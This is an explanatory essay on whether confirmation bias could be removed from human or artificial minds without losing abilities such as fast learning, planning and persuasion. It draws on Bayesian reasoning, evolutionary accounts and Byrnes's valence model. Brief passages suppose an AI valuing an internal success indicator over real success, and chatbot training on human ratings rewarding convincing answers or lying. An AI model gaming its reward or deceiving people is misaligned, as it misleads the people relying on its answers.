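# Can cognitive biases such as confirmation bias be removed from intelligence without losing useful capacities?

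## What a cognitive bias is, and what removing one would mean

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. It is one of dozens of cognitive biases that psychologists have described, and Nickerson's review *Confirmation Bias* (1998) counts it among the candidates for the most troublesome feature of human reasoning.

Researchers disagree about whether a mind could lack this bias and still do everything else as well. Some, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, think evolution added such biases to the human brain for social reasons, so a well-designed mind could do without them. Others, including Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), think desires will bias the beliefs of any agent that can direct its own thinking, and that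 the agent can only learn to correct for this.

Some of the disagreement comes from unclear terms. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) found that people use "bias" to mean many different things. The meaning of "removing" a bias is no clearer.

### Biased by what standard?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of a mind's judgements from a stated standard of good reasoning. Errors due to chance don't count. *Biases*, Bensinger's introduction to a collection of Yudkowsky's essays, illustrates the difference with an urn of seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone who draws ten may get four reds instead of three by chance, but this kind of error tends to shrink with more draws. If the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, every handful from the top will contain too many reds, and taking more handfuls will not correct the error.

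The standard causes more trouble. An obvious choice is truth: a judgement is biased if it misses the facts in a consistent direction. But people and animals also need to make good decisions, and a rule that produces good decisions can produce a great many false beliefs. The evolutionary psychologists Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, work through the case of an animal that sees a long thin shape in the grass. Suppose that sticks are nine times as common as snakes, that a needless jump costs 1 unit, and that ignoring a real snake costs 50. How much more should the shape look like a snake than like a stick before the animal jumps? The best threshold is the ratio of sticks to snakes multiplied by the ratio of the two costs:

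(9 ÷ 1) × (1 ÷ 50) = 0.18

So the animal should jump even when a stick is five times more likely than a snake to produce what it sees. Sticks are also more common, so the chance that it is seeing a snake is only about 2 per cent. The animal is far too jumpy if the aim is to hold true beliefs, but it is right to jump if the aim is to stay alive. Engineers set smoke detectors on the same principle.

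Whether the animal has a biased belief depends on what counts as a belief. Haselton and Nettle use the word for any case of behaving or reasoning as if something were true. McKay and Efferson, who refine the same theory, separate biased behaviour from biased belief. An animal that accurately put the chance of a snake at 2 per cent, then weighed the consequences of jumping and not jumping, would jump at exactly the same moments as one that overestimated the chance. The false belief is an advantage only if something limits the brain's capacity to form the accurate one. A useful capacity may therefore depend on biased behaviour without depending on biased belief.

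Another standard is the best reasoning a mind can do with limited time and memory. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, often work very well, but Hahn and Harris point out that by definition they will sometimes be wrong, and in systematic ways. Nickerson argues similarly that because people have little time to process new information and cannot produce every reason for a belief on demand, some reluctance to change their minds protects them from doing so too often. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), a post on the alignment research site Alignment Forum, adds a social example. A person with unlimited mental capacity could believe the truth and merely profess whatever pleased others, but real people have trouble keeping track of both what they believe and what they profess.

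Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, in *Adaptive rationality*, sort the reported biases accordingly, into heuristics, error-management effects like the jumpy animal's, and artifacts of the experiments. An artifact leaves nothing to remove. With the other two, removal may make beliefs truer and still leave the creature worse off, unless it gets more computing power or a better way of weighing costs in exchange. Much of the debate about confirmation bias takes truth as the standard, and so the interesting question is what else would change if a mind met it. ("Inductive bias", the assumptions that let a learner generalise at all, is a different matter, and Bensinger counts it as necessary.)

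### Search, interpretation and memory

A parent who is sure that sugar makes children wild can show confirmation bias in three ways. The parent might watch the children closely after birthday parties but hardly at all on other days (biased search), mistake ordinary running about for a sugar rush (biased interpretation), and a year later remember the riotous parties but not the quiet ones (biased memory). FORRT's glossary entry *Confirmation bias* covers all three, and a person can show one without the others. Nickerson adds that the selectivity is usually unwitting, unlike that of a defence lawyer who deliberately builds a one-sided case as part of the job.

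Search and memory are harder to judge than interpretation. Some selection is unavoidable because nobody can look at everything or remember everything, and Hahn and Harris warn that the right standard for it is hard to specify. Nickerson retells an example of an employer with a hunch that extroverts make the best salespeople. She checks the sales figures of her extroverts, finds them very good, and from then on hires only extroverts. This is a poor test of the hunch, since introverts might sell just as well, but it is good enough if her aim is to avoid hiring bad salespeople. She is using a positive test strategy, which means checking only cases where her hypothesis predicts a "yes", and she could do this without wanting to be proved right.

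The psychologist Robert MacDougall made a similar distinction in 1906, in a passage that Hahn and Harris quote. He considered selective attention harmless, and even the basis of an intelligible world, but worried about distorted evaluation of what it selected. He could imagine a mind without this selectivity only as "an absolutely dispassionate consciousness devoid of feeling and purpose", a view close to that of one side in the present dispute.

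### Bayes' rule and the honest use of a prior

For interpretation there is a clear mathematical standard. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a belief on new evidence, and it is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

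Suppose a manager has good reason to be 90 per cent sure that a supplier is reliable, which makes the prior odds 9 to 1. A delivery then fails in a way that is four times as likely with an unreliable supplier. The likelihood ratio is ¼, so the posterior odds are 9 × ¼ = 2.25 to 1, and the posterior probability is 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or about 0.69. The manager is not biased in still thinking the supplier is probably reliable, because one bad delivery does not outweigh the earlier reasons for confidence.

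A colleague also starts at 0.9 but ends at 0.85. Odds of 0.85 to 0.15 are about 5.7 to 1, so the colleague must have discounted the evidence, treating the failure as only about 1.6 times as likely with a bad supplier as with a good one, when the true figure was four. After one delivery, both still think the supplier is probably fine. If independent failures of the same kind continue, the manager drops below even odds at the second failure and the colleague only at the fifth.

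An observer who saw only the final 0.85 could not tell whether the colleague was biased, because someone who began at 0.96 and weighed the failure correctly would end in the same place. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, shows how easily this misleads researchers. He imagines people who read a study supporting the claim that humans are causing climate change, and who all agree that its likelihood ratio is 3. Daphne's probability for the claim rises from 33 per cent to 60, and Rita's from 1 per cent to 3. The gap between them grows from 32 points to 57, though neither has treated the evidence unfairly. Ron's probability does not change, because he had already read the study and taken it into account.

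Bayes' rule specifies how to update a belief given a likelihood ratio, but not how to determine that ratio. Kahan gives the example of a man convinced that humans are not warming the climate, who learns that the US National Academy of Sciences disagrees and concludes that its members must lack expertise. He has used his prior to set the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule allows this, and it may be sensible when checking the evidence properly would take more effort than avoiding a mistake is worth. But a person who always reasons this way will not correct a false belief however good the contrary evidence is, so Kahan also requires that the ratio come from criteria independent of what the person already thinks.

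In practice, bias and legitimate inference can be hard to tell apart. Scientists tend to be harder on studies that contradict the dominant hypothesis in their field. Nickerson reports the defence that they may believe such studies more often have small samples or poor methods. If they are right, some of their suspicion is a legitimate inference.

### Motivated reasoning

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as reasoning in which people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach. A wish is different from a prior belief. For example, a patient may believe that a lump is malignant and desperately want to be wrong. Usually, though, the wish and the belief favor the same conclusion, which makes them hard to tell apart.

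One way to separate them is to change how unwelcome a conclusion is while keeping the evidence the same. In an experiment Kahan describes, people with strong pro-market views, who tend to be sceptical about climate change, rated the evidence for global warming much more highly after reading about geoengineering, a technological fix that would spare business from emission limits. If only their prior beliefs had governed how they read the evidence, reading about geoengineering should have made no difference.

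Kahan therefore refuses to call politically motivated reasoning a form of confirmation bias. Nickerson and the Alignment Forum post use the term more widely and treat motivation as one of several causes, which is more convenient here. Nickerson insists on the other causes because people also favour hypotheses in which they have no stake. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read propose that one such cause is a mostly useful process that fits beliefs together into a coherent whole, but goes wrong when some of the beliefs are mistaken or carry too much weight. If they are right, a mind with no preference about the answer could still show confirmation bias.

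### Reinforcement learning and world-models

The argument about artificial minds depends on two ideas from machine learning. One is reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward. The learner estimates how much reward an action will bring, takes the action, and compares the result with the estimate. If it expected 2 and received 5, the prediction error is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises its estimate by a tenth of the error, to 2.3, and becomes more likely to take that action again. If the reward is lower than expected, it lowers its estimate and becomes less likely to repeat the action. *Valence and Beliefs* (Byrnes, 2023) treats the human brain as a learner of this type and counts mental moves among its actions, such as attending to something, following a line of thought, or dropping it.

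A world-model is the part of an agent that predicts what it will observe. It learns from its failed predictions, without needing a reward. In Byrnes's example, someone opens a wallet hoping to find it full of cash. They see that it isn't, and their world-model learns this regardless of what they wanted. An agent with only a world-model would seem incapable of wishful thinking. But an agent that also has a part for choosing actions decides where to look, and so decides what its world-model learns from.

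### Removal by design, learned correction, and what might be lost

Removal by design means building a mind so that the bias never arises. With learned correction, the mind still produces the bias, but habits acquired through education, feedback or reflection offset it. An iron ship has a similar problem because it pulls its own compass away from north. A shipbuilder can prevent the error by building in wood, or a navigator can correct for it with a table.

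A mind free of the bias by design should be free of it everywhere, including on unfamiliar subjects. Learned correction should be patchy and work best where mistakes have quick consequences. Byrnes notes that most people do not fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they would get wet if they did, whereas a false political belief rarely does its holder any direct harm. So we can't tell from one good test result whether a person or machine lacks the bias or has learned to correct for it.

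Some people doubt that biases can be removed without losing useful capacities, and they name several that might be lost. One is fast learning. An agent that can steer its own attention can seek out the most informative evidence, but Byrnes suspects that the same steering lets the agent's desires bias its thinking. Another is planning, because wanting a result keeps a mind searching for a way to get it.

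Persistence is an older candidate for a useful capacity that may depend on confirmation bias. Kepler mistakenly laboured to fit the planets' orbits to the five regular solids, and Nickerson credits the same commitment with carrying him through the years of calculation that produced his three correct laws. Devotion to an idea can therefore be useful, but Kepler did not necessarily have to overrate the evidence for his, since a person can judge a project unlikely to succeed and still think it worth twenty years of work.

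Bias may also help groups. When most geologists rejected continental drift and a few pursued it, their stubbornness spread the field's effort over both possibilities, and the philosopher Miriam Solomon argued that this helped the debate advance. Nickerson observes that she did not claim bias was the only way to divide the work like this, and that geology might have moved faster if the work had been divided another way.

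The last candidate is persuasion. People can more easily convince others of a self-serving claim if they sincerely believe it, and someone who judged the evidence accurately would have to lie or give up the advantage. Unlike faster learning or better planning, the designer of an artificial mind might be glad to leave this capacity out.

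## The argument that evolution added biases for social reasons

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is a plan for building an artificial mind that would stay benevolent as it became more capable. Some readers worried that such a mind would slant its beliefs in its own favour, as people do. Yudkowsky thought it wouldn't, because people do this for a reason that doesn't apply to machines. He explained that reason with a story about choosing a tribal chief.

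### Four candidates for chief

Twenty thousand years ago, four equally competent people want to be chief. One says openly that he wants the perks. Another wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else. A third wants to serve the tribe and wrongly believes he would do far better than his rivals. The fourth wants the perks and lies that she would do better than the others.

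Nobody has any reason to back the man who wants the perks. The modest candidate is honest but has nothing special to promise. The liar can promise a great deal, but people have evolved to detect lies. The man who overrates himself can make the same promises without lying, so he gathers the most support. Yudkowsky concludes that a mutation that caused this kind of honest mistake would spread in a tribe of unbiased people.

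The advantage of believing one's own grand promises, rather than lying, depends on how often the tribe catches liars. Suppose a grand promise wins 60 supporters, a modest one wins 40, and a candidate caught lying wins none. If the tribe never catches liars, a liar and a sincere candidate both win 60 with the grand promise, so sincerity adds nothing. If it catches half of them, the liar averages 30 and would do better with a modest promise, while the sincere candidate still wins 60. The argument also requires that the tribe notice insincerity more easily than error, since a tribe that judged competence well would see that the sincere candidate was wrong.

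Yudkowsky thinks the same pressure made people honestly believe that they seek power for the good of others. He thinks it also made them quick to accept claims that favour themselves or their political side, and to explain away the flaws in those claims. This would explain much motivated reasoning, but it doesn't obviously explain why a cook who is convinced that the oven runs hot notices only the burnt cakes, since the cook isn't trying to win anyone over.

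Yudkowsky wrote that an AI without this ancestry is as likely to bias its beliefs towards "an arbitrarily selected tadpole in some puddle" as towards itself. He then added that a malfunction is more likely to involve something inside the machine than a tadpole. For example, an AI might come to value an internal indicator of success instead of success itself. But he thought that to reproduce the human pattern, someone would need to evolve AIs that competed and cooperated, could lie to one another, and had an outward sign of belief that was hard to fake, like a human face. He thought this could not happen by accident, and that breeding AIs by their scores on cognitive tests would not produce it.

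He also expected an AI to benefit from lacking the bias. He thought human geniuses make one or two breakthroughs, then get stuck on their great idea and oppose progress until younger people arrive. A mind that did not age or rationalise could make the whole series of breakthroughs by itself.

Some of Yudkowsky's conditions seem less unusual now. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and an answer can earn a good rating by being convincing as well as by being right, so this training rewards persuasion. But a chatbot has no face that could reveal a lie, so by his reasoning the training would favour lying at least as much as sincere boasting.

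Yudkowsky still held the basic view in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, where he described people as running on "corrupted hardware" that makes taking power look like a service to the tribe. He therefore advised people not to do harm for a good end, but did not think a society of well-calibrated AIs would need the same rule.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers had been developing a similar idea since the 1970s. Liars may give off telltale cues, must make a mental effort to keep up the lie, and risk punishment if caught. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people evolved to deceive themselves because someone who believes the falsehood avoids the cues and the effort, and may be punished less severely. Overrating themselves also lets people show more confidence than is warranted,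 which has social advantages.

Von Hippel and Trivers argue that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because mental processes can operate separately, so that someone's unconscious memories and attitudes differ from the conscious ones. Yudkowsky's braggart is wrong, and perhaps no part of him knows it. But if some self-deceivers store the truth unconsciously, they can already form an accurate belief, and to remove the bias a designer would only have to give the conscious mind access to it.

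In 2011 most of the evidence for the theory concerned how people deceive themselves, and there was little evidence that this helped them deceive others. The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this link in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), with two experiments on 688 people in total. After participants did a demanding cognitive task, the experimenters told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had done better than their peers. When asked privately how well they thought they had done, this half were more overconfident than the rest.

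To test whether the confidence helped people persuade others, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave participants feedback that was partly random. This made some people more confident than others who had performed equally well, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. Without the randomness, ability could have explained the result, since able people might be both more confident and more convincing.

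This is good evidence for the braggart's advantage but weaker evidence about confirmation bias, because the participants were overrating their own performance. Someone who reads only one side of a dispute about taxes may argue for it more confidently, but may also be unprepared for an objection they have never heard.

### Choosing a belief for its payoff

Self-deception can sound paradoxical, but it is possible to write it down as a calculation. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes that people form beliefs in two unconscious stages. They first use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each hypothesis is. They then work out how much they would gain by believing each one:

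value of believing a hypothesis = (payoff if it is true × probability that it is true) + (payoff if it is false × probability that it is false)

The hypothesis with the highest value becomes the conscious belief. Suppose someone's first stage gives a probability of only 0.2 that the climate is changing dramatically. If believing in climate change has a payoff of 10 when it is real and 2 when it isn't, the value of that belief is (10 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.8) = 3.6. If the value of believing that climate change is a hoax is 2, the person will sincerely believe in climate change, despite having unconsciously judged it improbable. The payoffs could include money, safety or the admiration of friends.

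Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the reward for doing so, if God exists, is infinite. Rigoli suggests that people already choose many of their beliefs for their rewards, without knowing it. Rigoli's model needs an upper limit on how much a reward can influence belief. Without one, it would imply that an offer of a billion dollars could make someone sincerely believe that Putin is president of the United States.

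Rigoli models confirmation bias by adding a bonus for keeping one's current belief. People who change their minds look unsure of themselves, and several studies have found that people who show confidence are more persuasive. Suppose Jack and James have both said that they believe in climate change, and each gets 5 points for a true belief and 2 for a false one. Jack, who gets no bonus, will change his mind when the probability of climate change falls below one half. If James gets a bonus of 1 point for sticking to his view, he will keep it until the probability falls below one third. With a bonus of 3, he will keep it unless he is certain that it is false.

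Jack and James draw the same inference from the evidence. If human minds work like this, removing the bias means using the probability from the first stage as the belief and discarding the bonus.

The second stage also responds to the costs of mistakes. Rigoli describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people read about a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some of the fruit is deadly. They judged the child more likely to pick a poisonous apple when the father could put up a fence than when he could do nothing. The exaggeration is useful if it gets the fence built, but as with the animal that jumps at sticks, an accurate estimate would work just as well if the father weighed the costs properly.

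In the model, only the rewards of holding a belief matter, so merely wanting something to be true has no effect, which is surprising for a theory of motivated reasoning. If a sunny day would please someone equally whether or not they had expected it, the pleasure adds the same amount to the value of either belief and cancels out. Some experiments on wishful thinking have found optimism, some pessimism and some neither, so this may be a point in the model's favour. Rigoli doesn't claim to have shown that people make these calculations, though, and some researchers think that inference alone, including doubts about the reliability of sources, can explain confirmation bias.

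### Reasoning as a tool for argument

In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber (2011) give a social explanation that does not depend on self-flattery. A listener who trusts everybody is easy to deceive, and one who trusts nobody misses a lot of useful information. Arguments help because a speaker the listener doesn't trust can show that a claim follows from things the listener already accepts, and the listener can check the steps.

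Mercier and Sperber think that reasoning, by which they mean consciously producing and judging reasons, evolved mainly for arguing with other people. A speaker who wants to convince someone needs arguments for their own side, so they expect people to be biased when producing arguments. They expect people to be much fairer when evaluating arguments, because a listener who wants to be well informed needs to tell good arguments from bad ones.

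Some of their evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. About 10 per cent of people get this right alone. Many pick E and 4, then spend their effort justifying that choice. The success rate in groups was about 80 per cent. Transcripts show that most members changed their answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them that it was wrong.

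People who dislike the rule can do quite well on the task alone. Dawson and colleagues used rules that stated a stereotype about a group. More than half of the participants who belonged to the group and found the stereotype unflattering solved the problem, compared with under 20 per cent in every other condition. Mercier and Sperber take results like this as evidence against the view that confirmation bias comes from limited working memory, since the task's logic is no easier for someone who wants to refute the rule.

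In *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?*, the philosopher Uwe Peters (2020) describes a similar finding by Trouche and colleagues. The researchers had people write arguments about simple reasoning problems, then asked them to assess arguments that supposedly came from others but included some of their own. About half the participants didn't notice, and more than half of those rejected their own arguments, more often when the arguments were invalid. So people can find faults in their own reasoning when they think somebody else produced it, which gives some hope that the bias could be removed without damaging the ability to reason.

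Mercier and Sperber think that groups benefit from the bias because it divides the work, much the same reason Solomon gave for the geologists. Each member looks for arguments for one solution, and the others test those arguments. Simulations can help show whether biased groups do better. But students divide the work in the same way when a teacher assigns them positions in a debate, and they don't have to believe in their side.

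Peters collects other objections to the theory. Kim Sterelny points out that a speaker who has anticipated an objection has had time to prepare a good answer, and Catarina Dutilh Novaes notes that people who offer poor arguments risk looking foolish and losing collaborators. These objections imply that a good persuader should know the opposing case well. Mercier and Sperber reply that letting the audience raise its objections takes much less effort than guessing them all in advance.

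*What is the Function of Reasoning?* disputes the theory's assumption that people gain by getting others to share their beliefs. This is often untrue. For example, a forager who knows where the ripe fruit is may do better if everyone else is mistaken about it.

The claim that people evaluate arguments fairly is also hard to test. People often rate a study as badly conducted when they dislike its conclusion, which looks like biased evaluation. Mercier and Sperber say these people are producing counterarguments, not evaluating the study. They may be right, but if every unfair evaluation is explained this way, it is hard to see what result would refute the claim.

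### Beliefs that make themselves true

Peters proposes that confirmation bias evolved partly because it helps people change others to fit their beliefs. Suppose a teacher wrongly believes that a pupil is above average. She gives him harder work and encourages him, he tries harder, and he becomes above average. If she had dropped the belief at his first bad mark, he might not have improved this much. Peters cites several studies in which such expectations were self-fulfilling only when the person holding them was certain.

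Unlike the story of the four candidates, this account covers beliefs that nobody wants to be true. Even members who disliked their tribe's expectations about who does what could help sustain them, and Peters thinks the resulting conformity made people easier to predict and cooperate with. He acknowledges that the same process can sustain harmful stereotypes. He also says that self-fulfilling beliefs have limited power and tend to work only when the other person is able to change.

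If Peters is right, a teacher without the bias might lose some of her influence. But she doesn't need the biased teacher's belief that the pupil is already above average. She could believe, accurately and with equal certainty, that he will become above average if she treats him as able. This requires her to understand how her expectations affect him. The biased teacher gets the same result without that understanding, which may be why evolution would favour the bias.

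### What a designer could leave out

If these theories are right and confirmation bias exists because it helps people persuade and influence one another, then a mind that was never selected for persuasion could lack the bias without being less accurate. It would probably be more accurate, but it would lose some influence over others.

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to check this kind of claim in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), which is about human enhancement. They ask why evolution hasn't already made the change if it would be an improvement. A good answer might be that the trade-offs have changed since the trait evolved, that evolution selected for something other than what we want, or that it couldn't reach the better design.

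The trade-offs have changed only partly for people since they were hunter-gatherers. A hunter-gatherer could be wrong about most distant matters with little consequence, whereas people today vote and invest their savings based on their beliefs about them. But being persuasive still helps people, as it did the overconfident participants in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments. Someone who gave up overconfidence might invest better but do worse in job interviews. An AI built to analyse medical data doesn't need to impress interviewers, so it wouldn't lose this benefit.

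The difference in goals is a much better answer. Natural selection favored braggarts who became chief, whether or not they were the best leaders for the tribe. People who want accurate advice from a machine are in the tribe's position, so they have no reason to copy a trait that helped candidates win but harmed the tribe.

Evolution may have been unable to produce a mind with perfect control of its expression and plenty of spare memory. Such a mind would not need self-deception to be influential, so it could stay accurate. It would also be a flawless liar, which is worse for everyone who deals with it than someone who sincerely believes their own boasts. A machine that is both accurate and honest will sometimes be less persuasive.

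The test gives a reason to think confirmation bias is dispensable, provided the social theories are right about its origin. If the bias also comes from how minds process information, a mind designed without the social pressures will still have it.

### Bias where there is nobody to persuade

Mercier and Sperber have themselves written that evidence of the bias throughout human cognition, and not just in reasoning, would weaken their theory. Michel and Peters (2020), in *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason*, claim to have found such evidence in perception. (This is the neuroscientist Megan Peters, not Uwe Peters.)

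In an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon, people watched a cloud of moving dots, some drifting in a common direction and the rest moving at random. They judged whether the drift was clockwise or anticlockwise of a marker. On 30 per cent of trials they then estimated the drift's exact direction, and their estimates were too far from the marker. Stocker and Simoncelli found that a model fitted such results best if it set the probability of the rejected side to zero once the person had chosen. People who chose "clockwise" apparently then estimated the direction as if anticlockwise were impossible.

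Confidence shows a similar pattern. Koizumi and colleagues showed people two overlapping striped patterns and asked which had the higher contrast. The contrasts were 25 and 15 per cent in some trials and 50 and 30 per cent in others. Because the ratio was the same, people were right equally often, but they were more confident when both contrasts were higher. They seemed to count the evidence for their choice and neglect the evidence against it, which had grown in proportion. Odegaard and colleagues tested rhesus monkeys on moving dots, and Michel and Peters report that the monkeys show this bias in confidence too, although monkeys don't argue with each other.

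Mercier and Sperber say that people thinking in private are often rehearsing, looking for reasons in advance because somebody may challenge them later. In experiments by Ditto and colleagues, people who got a worrying result from a fake medical test searched their own histories for reasons to doubt it. On this view, they were preparing a defence. Someone who looks for their keys in the pocket where they remember putting them is trusting their memory without reasoning, and Mercier and Sperber don't count that as a bias.

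Neither answer works for the monkeys. A defender of the theory could say that the perceptual effect only resembles confirmation bias, and there is disagreement about how to explain the dot results. Michel and Peters reply that one explanation for both is simpler than two. This isn't decisive, since confirmation bias probably has several causes. But an agent that commits to a decision and then underweights the evidence against it has a confirmation bias, even if there is more to the bias in people.

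Uwe Peters replies instead that a trait that evolved for one purpose can have effects elsewhere. For example, people respond warmly to babies' faces, and also to adults with round faces and large eyes. A bias that evolved for beliefs about other people might likewise affect beliefs about physics. This could explain why people are biased about the climate, even though it doesn't respond to their expectations. The explanation is less convincing for an effect that also appears in monkeys when they watch dots.

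The social theories may explain why people are as biased as they are, especially about themselves and their politics, but not why they are biased at all. Byrnes takes roughly this position, accepting the social account only "on the margin".

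## The argument that desires will always affect the beliefs of a capable agent

The social theories explain confirmation bias by its effect on other people. Byrnes, a physicist by training and now a research fellow at Astera, starts instead from how a brain controls its own thinking, so his explanation could also apply to an agent that never has to persuade anyone. In *Valence and Beliefs*, he argues that an agent able to choose what it thinks about will choose partly by what it wants, and that this will affect its beliefs. He thinks this ability is useful and that no practical design can keep it without some bias, but he doesn't claim that the bias itself is useful.

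### How a wish can change a world-model

A world-model learns what is there whether or not the person likes it, as with the empty wallet. But a wish can influence what the person looks at. Byrnes imagines that he wants to sincerely believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't simply decide to believe it, but he can search for news about violent socialists, read the top fifty stories, and avoid thinking about how bad this method is. His world-model will then learn the belief in the ordinary way.

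Suppose he has already read 100 randomly chosen stories about socialists, 3 of which involved violence. A world-model that simply counted would estimate the rate at 3 per cent. After the fifty new stories, its estimate would rise to 53 out of 150, or about 35 per cent, even if every story is true.

A more careful learner would not make this mistake. It would know that it had searched for violence, and that such a search would turn up fifty stories whether or not socialists were unusually violent. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the estimate should barely move. So selective reading produces the false belief only if the reader also avoids thinking about how they selected the stories, which is why control of attention is so important to the argument.

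Confirmation bias can arise in the same way without any deliberate plan. Suppose a woman dislikes the idea of doubting one of her beliefs, perhaps because her friends would respect her less, or because she hates being confused and having to rethink everything connected to the belief. She has learned that when she honestly tries to understand a good opposing argument, she sometimes ends up with doubts. So when she sees the headline of an article against her view, she foresees the doubts and doesn't want to read the article. She may avoid it even if she sincerely wishes she were more open-minded.

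She avoids the article only because she can plan ahead and foresee where it might lead. Byrnes says people are "too good" at this kind of planning. But an even better planner would also foresee the harm of staying wrong, so it isn't obvious that more intelligence makes the problem worse.

### The coconut and the widget

In Byrnes's account, valence is the brain's signal of how good or bad the current thought is. The brain tends to keep thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence. A thought's valence depends on the ideas in it. In *Valence & Normativity*, the previous post in his series, he gives the example of someone who finds the moon cool and whose brain has learned to raise the valence of any thought that includes the moon.

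Suppose someone wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how. They imagine the coconut open and look for a plausible way to get there. If the imagined result contributes +5 and the boring task of going through the toolbox contributes −1, the thought has a valence of +4 and they keep searching. The numbers are only illustrative, but an attractive goal can keep someone going through boring steps in this way.

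A designer looking for flaws in a new widget has to imagine it failing, which would be embarrassing and mean a lot of extra work. If that prospect contributes −5 to the value of a thought about the hinge, and the thought's mild interest contributes +1, the total is −4. The designer will tend to drop the thought and take any excuse to stop looking for flaws. They keep believing the widget works because they never thought about the hinge long enough to find out otherwise.

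Byrnes thinks this is why organisations often have a separate "red team" attack a plan. Its members want the plan to fail, so they enjoy finding flaws. The same mechanism can make people underrate themselves. A small child told to pick up a bowl without help may want to prove that the request is unreasonable, and will then struggle dramatically with a task they can easily do.

Anxious people don't fit this pattern. When a child misses a curfew, a parent may imagine an injury, an arrest and a murder in quick succession without wanting any of them. Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample to his claim that an attractive ending drives the search. He attributes it to involuntary attention, which works like a bad itch. The parent drops each horrible thought, but anxiety keeps their attention on the same subject, so the next thought is horrible too.

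The commenter StartAtTheEnd replied that worry is central to how people think, because the brain's main function is survival. If so, people may look for flaws more readily than the widget example suggests. Worry also shows that a mind can search for possible outcomes it doesn't want if something other than its wishes holds its attention. An AI designer might be able to reproduce this kind of search without the distress.

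### When feelings help to define concepts

Byrnes proposes a second way for desires to affect beliefs. He thinks the brain treats valence as a kind of sense data, like hunger or balance, and uses it to sort things into categories. This is obvious for words like "pest" and "flourishing". But someone who likes religion and dislikes Scientology is also more likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion.

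He uses this to help explain the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person or thing influences more specific judgements. For example, someone who dislikes Ahmed may find it hard to judge how well he dances ballet, because "talented" is partly a category for things people like.

Byrnes doubts that a mind should do without this altogether. A brain builds a world-model mainly to make better decisions, so it helps if its categories reflect what is good and bad. The halo effect is also often accurate. For example, a company that makes great mufflers probably makes good tyres. Even a stranger's likes and dislikes can be informative. If a stranger says he likes fleeps and dislikes floops, someone who has never heard of either has a little evidence that a fleep is not a type of floop.

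Some apparent examples may not be errors. Finucane and colleagues (2000) asked people to rate the risks and benefits of technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. People who rated the benefits high tended to rate the risks low, especially when they were short of time, and reading that the benefits were high generally lowered their ratings of the risks. The researchers concluded that people relied on a general feeling about each technology. Byrnes suggests that some participants may have taken "how beneficial" to mean "how good overall", in which case they misunderstood the question.

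Gunnar Zarncke, another commenter, was not convinced that the brain needs valence as an input. He thought it could form the same categories by observing its own thoughts. A designer might also be able to record an agent's liking for a company separately from its beliefs about the company's tyres, and let the agent use one as evidence about the other. Byrnes only guesses that there was a good evolutionary reason for mixing the two, and his main argument about AI doesn't depend on that guess.

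### An AI that steers its own thinking, or one that cannot

That argument is in a footnote, and Byrnes says it "seems pretty watertight" to him. An AI that can use its full intelligence and motivation to improve its own thinking, including by picking the most informative things to learn, will be at least somewhat prone to motivated reasoning. Byrnes has a hard time believing that an AI that can't do this will ever do innovative science as well as people do. His examples of AIs that can't are GPT-4 and AIXItl, a theoretical agent that searches through every program up to a certain length and running time.

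He is more cautious in the main text. His "guess" is that there is no practical way to stop desires from affecting beliefs in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He thinks an AGI without this problem is possible, but would be much less competent or learn much more slowly.

If an AI can steer its own thinking, what it wants will almost certainly affect what it studies, and so what it knows. But this isn't necessarily a bias. A doctor who wants to cure malaria will learn far more about mosquitoes than about beetles, and everything she believes about mosquitoes may be true. To establish that the AI will be biased, Byrnes has to show that it will avoid thoughts that would correct its mistakes.

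A good planner might not do this. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the widget has a flaw, which would cost 10 to fix now or 100 after the launch. A thorough search costs 2 and is certain to find any flaw. On average the search saves 0.2 × (100 − 10) = 18, so a designer who judged it by its consequences would be keen to do it. The designer in the example stops because their brain reacts to the unpleasant idea of failure, even though the search makes failure less likely.

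Yet an agent that has to judge thousands of thoughts can't work out the consequences of each one, so it needs shortcuts, and any shortcut will sometimes be wrong. This makes it plausible that such an AI would have some bias, but not that it would have much. If its wishes distorted one belief in a million, Byrnes's claim would be true but would matter little in practice.

Even a perfect planner might sometimes prefer ignorance. If being wrong about a question would do it no harm, it has no reason to read the other side's arguments when it finds reading them unpleasant. But it could remain uncertain about the question, and it would end up overconfident only if it also forgot how little it had read.

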